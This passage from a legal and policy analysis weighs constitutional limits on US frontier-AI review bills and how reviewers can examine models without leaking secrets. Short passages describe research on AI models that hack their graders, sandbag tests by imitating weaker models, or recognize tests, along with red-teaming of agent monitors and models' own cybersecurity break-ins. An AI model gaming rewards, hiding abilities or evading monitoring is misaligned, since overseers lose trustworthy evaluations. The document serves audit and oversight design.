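The exchange argument fails if the duty begins with internal use, because the company has not yet asked to sell anything. The government would then have a better argument that a confidential review takes no property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court added that health and safety inspections generally will not be takings when the government makes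 them a condition of a permit, license or registration. Access for the IVO would fit that description well if the FRONTIER Act made it a condition of registration.

A developer's claim for payment also depends on how long the reviewer keeps the weights and what it does with them. The Hornes lost their raisins, while a developer that hands over a copy still has its model. A reviewer that tests the weights for three weeks and then deletes them seems to be conducting an inspection. If an agency kept the copy and used it for its own hacking operations, the arrangement would look much more like the raisin program, and the developer would have a serious claim.

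### Searches: Burger and Patel

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. An inspector usually needs the owner's consent, a warrant or some other procedure that lets a neutral person check the demand. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court applied an exception for closely regulated industries. Police had inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because owners in such an industry can expect little privacy. It set three conditions for these inspections:

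- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to serve that interest.
- The statute does the work of a warrant, by telling owners what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck the ordinance down 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

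Whether frontier AI could be the fifth closely regulated industry is uncertain. A developer would point out that no federal law regulates it closely. The government would cite Donovan v. Dewey (1981), in which the Court upheld surprise mine inspections and said a long history of regulation could not be essential, because Congress could then never authorize such inspections for a new and dangerous industry like nuclear power. In Patel, the Court also stressed that running a hotel does not in itself pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A judge might well find that training a model that can attack power grids does pose such a risk. Still, the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years, so Congress would be unwise to write a review law that depends on adding another.

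S. 2938 would probably fail a Fourth Amendment challenge even if AI counted as a closely regulated industry. The Energy Department's power to demand materials is so open-ended that the bill is a poor substitute for a warrant. If AI does not count as closely regulated, the bill has the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance, because it provides no review before a company must comply. A company that refuses owes at least $1 million a day. A court could save the bill by reading a right to review into it, but the company would have to sue to find out.

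S. 5061 is easier to defend because it requires the same access from every covered provider at the same stage, which leaves officials little room to harass one company. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a similar standing duty on banks to report large cash transactions. But in 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance requiring Airbnb to hand over records on its hosts every month, partly because of the volume of data and because there was no chance for review beforehand. Requiring a complete set of model weights is much more intrusive than requiring a report of a cash deposit, so S. 5061 should also provide for review before disclosure.

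The FRONTIER Act cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by using private reviewers. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. The amendment probably also applies when an IVO demands records that a statute entitles it to see. The company's freedom to choose its IVO makes the intrusion milder, but the company and the IVO could still disagree about a particular request.

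Patel does not require a warrant or a long trial. The Court suggested that an administrative subpoena would do if the recipient could challenge it before complying. A review law could satisfy this with five steps:

1. The reviewer sends a written demand that lists the material and explains why the review needs it.
2. The company has five working days to comply or object.
3. An administrative law judge or a federal court rules within ten days on whether the statute authorizes the demand, whether the material is relevant and whether the burden is reasonable.
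4. Until the ruling, the company preserves the material and does not release the model, and no fine accrues if its objection was reasonable.
5. In a genuine emergency, the reviewer may act first and defend the demand immediately afterward.

Patel is a direct precedent for preserving the material, because the Court noted that police could guard a guest register while the owner sought review. The same hearing could decide whether the law covers the model. The judge should be independent of the officials who want the material, so the Under Secretary would be a poor choice to settle disputes over the Under Secretary's own demands.

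### Speech: telling the government and telling the public

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts apply it with varying strictness. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to most rules on commercial speech, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no broader than necessary. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a requirement to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's services need only be reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

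Requiring a company to give an agency existing files in confidence barely raises a compelled-speech issue. Courts routinely enforce subpoenas for documents without treating them as compelled speech, because the recipient does not have to say anything new. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because only the Commission, not the public, would see the information.

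Reports that the company must write for the government are a little more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* interprets Stolfi as applying strict scrutiny to such reports only if they require a political or ideological statement, and notes that the standard for other reports is unclear. A year before Stolfi, in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, even though the state had to keep those assessments confidential. A model review law would be safest if it asked companies for test results, logs and descriptions of safeguards, and left opinions to the reviewer.

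California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their generative AI systems, covering at least 12 topics, such as the sources of the data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law covers models released since 2022 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Three days earlier, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

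On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified what was special about its own data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Any developer that sues early must describe its secret precisely enough for a court to protect it, which means showing the judge, probably under seal, the material it wants to keep from others.

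The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal reasoned that strict scrutiny normally applies to a duty to inform the public directly, but that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction. He noted that the evidence did not yet show whether the law requires more than necessary.

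The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by November 28 and that developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling against California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

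Lawyers disagree mainly about the level of scrutiny. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of California's law expect the state to win, but fear that a broad ruling for xAI could also bring down the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such a ruling would also threaten the FRONTIER Act's publication duties, but would do much less damage to confidential review.

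A federal safety law would have a better justification than AB 2013 has. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes xAI's argument that the state relied only on "consumer curiosity". Preventing attacks on hospitals is a weightier interest. But Bernal's reason for applying intermediate scrutiny might not apply to a federal law. The part of a published safety framework that deals with models the company uses only internally does not help anyone choose a product, so a court might not regard it as commercial speech.

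The FRONTIER Act is most open to challenge where it requires a company to publish the redacted report of its own IVO. If the IVO judges the company's safeguards inadequate, the company must publish an opinion it disagrees with. Congress could avoid this by having the Under Secretary publish the report instead. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their money reached charity, but suggested that the state could publish the same figures itself. The company could still ask for redactions, so its trade secrets would be just as safe.

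The bill also lacks a severability clause, and it should add one that specifies which provisions survive if a court strikes down a publication duty. A court could block the federal duty but leave the preemption of state laws in place, and then neither level of government could require the report.

### One demand under all three tests

Suppose S. 2938 is in force, and on May 25 the Energy Department demands the March model's weights and all of its training data by the next day. The company refuses and asks a court to block the demand.

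The company's takings argument would probably not stop either transfer, because the company can sue for compensation later. The department could also argue that testing the weights in confidence and then deleting them is not a taking. The company would reply that the bill requires neither confidentiality nor deletion, and that, like the tobacco companies, it is challenging the demand before submitting anything. Publishers may also have licensed some of the training data to the company in confidence, in which case they could bring their own claims.

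The search argument is the company's best. The company has one day to comply and no neutral official to object to. If it asked a judge and the ruling took ten days, it would risk at least $10 million. The demand for the weights is otherwise reasonable, since nobody can test a model without access to it. The demand for all the data is much harder to justify. To find out whether the company trained the model on 5,000 particular test questions, the department can have a search program run on the company's computers. At 10 kilobytes per match, the results would total no more than 50 megabytes, about one three-millionth of the full 160 terabytes.

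The speech argument is weak for both. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code is speech, and the company might argue that its weights are speech too. Even if a court agreed, the department is asking for a copy of an existing file, which doesn't require the company to say anything. The argument would be much stronger if the department ordered the company to post a description of its data online.

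| Ground | Weights | Training data | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takings | Weak while testing is confidential and temporary | Weak, but third parties may also have claims | Written terms on secrecy, use and deletion, with Tucker Act suits preserved |
| Search | Strong on procedure, weak on relevance | Strong on both | Review before penalties, and a search on the company's own computers |
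| Speech | Weak | Weak unless the company must publish | Confidential submission, with the government publishing the results |

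## Protecting secrets while reviewers examine a model

A review can expose a company's secrets because reviewers see sensitive material and may take some of it away. A law can control these two risks separately. The March company could let an outside team run any test on the weights while making it very hard for the team to leave with a copy.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What a reviewer can find | What could leak |
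|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model gives dangerous answers or completes hacking tasks | Unreleased abilities, and answers that a rival could use as training data |
| Partial internals, such as the model's full written reasoning | Signs that the model recognizes a test or conceals its aims | Better training data, and some details of the design |
| Full weights | What the model can do after an attacker retrains it | The model itself |
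| Training records | Whether the model trained on the test questions, and which problems the company knew about | Training methods, including those that failed |

A dishonest reviewer with query access could distill a smaller model from the answers. In 2025 DeepSeek improved several small models with about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with its larger model R1. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totaled 4 billion tokens. If the March model's reviewer has 10,000 test questions and each answer takes 20,000 tokens, the tests need 200 million tokens. A cap of 500 million would leave room to repeat the tests but limit a dishonest reviewer to an eighth of the estimated DeepSeek total.

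Disclosing part of a model's internals can reveal more than a company expects. Some services have shown customers the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this kind of information to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, though not the other layers.

Weights and training records need different protection. The March model's weights take up 800 gigabytes, so the company can block most thefts of them by limiting how much data leaves its building. That limit would not stop a reviewer from memorizing a training method, so protecting training methods depends mainly on rules about reviewers.

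### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones will make a model misbehave. Access to the weights lets the auditor calculate promising attacks and look for the cause of a failure. They also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their argument relied mostly on earlier research into separate techniques, so it did not establish how much difference deeper access makes in a complete audit.

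In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The comparison is small, and we can't tell whether the weights or the data mattered more because the fourth team had neither.

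*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor and colleagues, studied how to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another tried to identify which ones. Querying the models failed because those hiding their abilities convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internal activity looked more promising but produced false alarms. The most effective method was to train a model briefly on correct solutions, and even one example was enough to restore its full performance. A reviewer using this method needs to be able to have the model retrained but does not need a copy of the weights, because the company could run the training on its own computers at the reviewer's request.

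Some problems are in the systems around a model. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of the nonprofit evaluator's publications, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Queries to a model would probably not have exposed these weaknesses.

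Preparing for a review can also help a company find incidents it has missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of its models' four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

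The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of audit thoroughness, called AI Assurance Levels, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026). At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A review law could require a level and let the regulator update the methods. That would be more durable than specifying a list of files, though the upper levels depend on techniques that researchers have yet to develop.

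### Reviewing on the developer's premises

In US patent cases, one side's experts often need to read the other side's source code, and courts already have a routine for protecting it. Under a template order from the federal court for Northern California, the experts read the code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can request only limited printouts.

A model review could use a similar room with more computing power. The reviewer's programs would run on the same computers as the weights, and only the results would leave. If the company allowed one gigabyte out each day, the scores and transcripts would usually fit, but copying out the weights would take 800 days.

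During on-site review, a developer that can watch the tests can learn the questions and train its next model to answer them. Some newer chips offer a partial solution because they keep data encrypted during processing and can prove which program is running. If the reviewer and developer agreed on a program in advance, the chips would hide the weights from the reviewer and the questions from the developer. This is harder to set up for a model that runs on many chips at once, so a law should allow the technique without depending on it.

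Classified tests are the hardest to run on site. The NSA cannot put secret questions about foreign weapons on an ordinary company server, so it would need a government-approved secure room at each large developer, with cleared staff to run it. Moving the weights to the agency is simpler, which is the best argument for the approach in S. 5061.

### Conflicts of interest and moves to a rival

A security clearance helps protect secrets from foreign governments, but an evaluator with a clearance may still own shares in a rival. The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. The ban does not cover interests in the developer's rivals, so an auditor's employee who used to work for a competitor and still holds $2 million of its shares could examine the March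 company, provided the audit report listed the conflict. For IVOs, the Act leaves the detailed conflict rules to the Under Secretary. Those rules should exclude anyone with a significant stake in any frontier developer.

The U.S. Senate's S. 5061 deliberately brings developers' experts onto its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Members must disclose their employment and financial ties, and may not take part in deliberations or votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. But the Board may discuss proprietary business information in closed sessions, and the bill does not expressly require members to leave while others describe a rival's model. Members also help design the tests that their own employers' models will face. Congress could let developers' experts advise on general methods while withholding the actual test questions and other companies' information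 from them.

Neither bill stops an evaluator from going to work for a rival. An IVO in San Francisco could not prevent this by contract, because California generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A federal statute could override that rule.

A long ban on working for rival developers would make reviewers hard to recruit, because few people understand frontier models well enough to review them and many would refuse a job that closed off most of the industry. Courts use a narrower restriction in patent cases. Under the Northern California model order, people who have seen the other side's confidential technical material may not help draft patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends, but they can still change employers. A review law could similarly let a former evaluator join a rival's safety team at once but require a year's wait before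 joining its training team. The waiting period should apply only to people who saw training records, because someone who only sent queries has much less to pass on.

Reviewers are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for public models and used up a large amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An IVO that works for several developers would be an even more attractive target, which is another reason to keep weights out of its offices.

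### Narrow tailoring or transfer

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer may impose reasonable security protocols on its IVO if they are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". In constitutional cases, courts use "narrowly tailored" for rules that are not much broader than their purpose requires, and a judge would probably read the Act in a similar way. Suppose the March company is in the top tier and imposes four rules on its IVO:

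- Reviewers must use company laptops and leave their phones outside.
- Nobody may copy the weights.
- A company lawyer reads all notes before they leave the building.
- Reviewers may send the model only 100 queries a day.

The first two rules should pass easily. The third is acceptable if the lawyer can remove only technical secrets and the IVO can contest each removal, but otherwise it would let the company edit the findings. The fourth fails because a larger limit would protect the company's secrets about as well. At 100 queries a day, a set of 10,000 test questions would take 100 days.

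The IVO's assessment report must describe any material limit on its access. This rule gives the company a reason to grant access, because a reader who learns that the IVO never saw the training records will place less trust in a favorable opinion. However, the rule works slowly, since the next report may be months away. The company could also try to redact the description from the public copy, so Congress should require that the description always be public, except for any technical detail in it.

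The Act gives large developers much more freedom to restrict ordinary auditors than IVOs. A developer may limit auditors' note-taking, copying and removal of materials, or make them work on its premises, and the Act does not require these restrictions to be reasonable or narrowly tailored. Auditors still have a right to timely access. Their reports must describe the information they reviewed, but the Act does not expressly require them to list what the developer withheld. The rules for IVOs would work equally well for auditors.

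The Act also requires an IVO to keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years, but a developer may reasonably insist that none of them leave its building. A sealed archive at the developer's site could satisfy both requirements. The IVO would hold a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it could later prove the archive was intact.

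S. 5061 has no equivalent rules on protocols for weights provided to the NSA. It requires a company to provide "access" to the model, so a company might offer the NSA a terminal in the company's building. But the bill lists the files necessary to operate the model, which suggests its drafters expected the NSA to run the model itself. The bill does not limit how many copies the NSA makes or set a deadline for deleting them.

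| | FRONTIER Act | S. 5061 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights stay | Usually with the developer | Probably with the NSA |
| Who sets the security rules | The developer, within limits | The NSA |
| Must the reviewer report limits on its access? | Yes, for IVOs | No |
| Main danger | The developer hides something | Someone steals or misuses the copy |

### Guarding a government store of weights

Giving the agency a copy of the model's weights adds risk, however well the agency guards it. If thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the company and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the agency, the combined chance is about 3 percent. A government store would also hold several rivals' models in one place.

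Deleting models promptly would reduce the damage from a break-in. If the NSA received 60 models a year and deleted each after 21 days, it would hold three or four at a time. If it kept them all, it would have 300 after five years. Models lose value as they age, but many would still be useful to a criminal or a hostile government.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. Only the highest level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and Nevo and colleagues judge that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. This counts in the NSA's favor, since few organizations know more about such attacks. The agency could also use that knowledge to help developers protect the copies they already have.

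S. 5061 would direct the NSA's director to use, as far as practicable, the infrastructure provided under section 5.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 for the test-bed. That section launched a pilot program to give researchers computing power, data and other resources for AI work. Computers meant to be widely shared are a poor place to keep an unreleased hacking model or weights that a company must keep from its rivals. The bill requires the test-bed to be secure but sets no standard for security, and it opens the test-bed to other federal agencies and private participants. Congress should allow outsiders to test models only by querying them, with no access to the files.

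The NSA's record gives some reason for caution. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had apparently come from the agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world, and hospitals in Britain had to cancel appointments and turn away patients. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for years before warning Microsoft.

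The agency could also keep secret a software flaw that the March model found during its review. Several agencies now decide together whether to disclose such flaws, but that process is executive policy, which a president can change. The guidance that S. 5061 requires from the NSA does not clearly cover flaws the model finds in other companies' software. A review law could require the agency to report those flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time, unless a senior official outside the agency approved a delay.

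Keeping the weights on the developer's premises would make a ban on other uses easier to enforce. The company would control the chips and could see how long they ran, even if it could not read the reviewers' questions. If the NSA had its own copy, the company would be unlikely to find out how the agency used it. If a classified test requires transferring the weights, the law should provide for separate staff, a log of every use, open to an inspector general, and a signed certificate of deletion.

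### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR several kinds of access in 2026, with different rights over what METR published. METR (2026) evaluated the model Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

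| Published | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The model and its reasoning, by query, for ten business days; scores on 212 benchmarks; written answers and an interview | Could review and edit it |
| October 20 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| November 5 | Internal data on models, computing power and staff; about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

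The terms improved during the fall. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

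METR was more independent than an IVO would be in one respect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for just over 11 weeks, or roughly 140 person-days. A reviewer would need about nine people to do as much in the 21 days that S. 5061 allows, and METR studied only one question at one company.

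However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could ask for more access and would have to report a refusal.

Private material changed METR's conclusions in both October and November. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

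The November case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

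The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the private evidence supported. METR corrected that impression without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. This case is the strongest practical argument for confidential review, because under publication rules alone the public would have had only the August wording.

Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Its November estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other developers' models. Readers can see that the estimate is fragile, but they cannot examine the redacted evidence that persuaded METR to settle near two. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that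 could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, because a rival would want evidence of what speeds up research, but it also covers much of the evidence the public would need.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A review law should give every reviewer the right to make such disclosures. Another useful rule would require developers to give reviewers both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, as Anthropic did for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so that reviewers can judge whether the missing passages matter.

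A statute could require every reviewer to give two conclusions, one based on what the public can read and one based on everything the reviewer saw. METR (2026) did this in May when it examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

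If the two conclusions differ, the public has to rely on the reviewer. A second reviewer could then examine the same secret material. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Congress could require such an assessment whenever a favorable conclusion depends mainly on redacted evidence, and require a different IVO to conduct it on the developer's premises.
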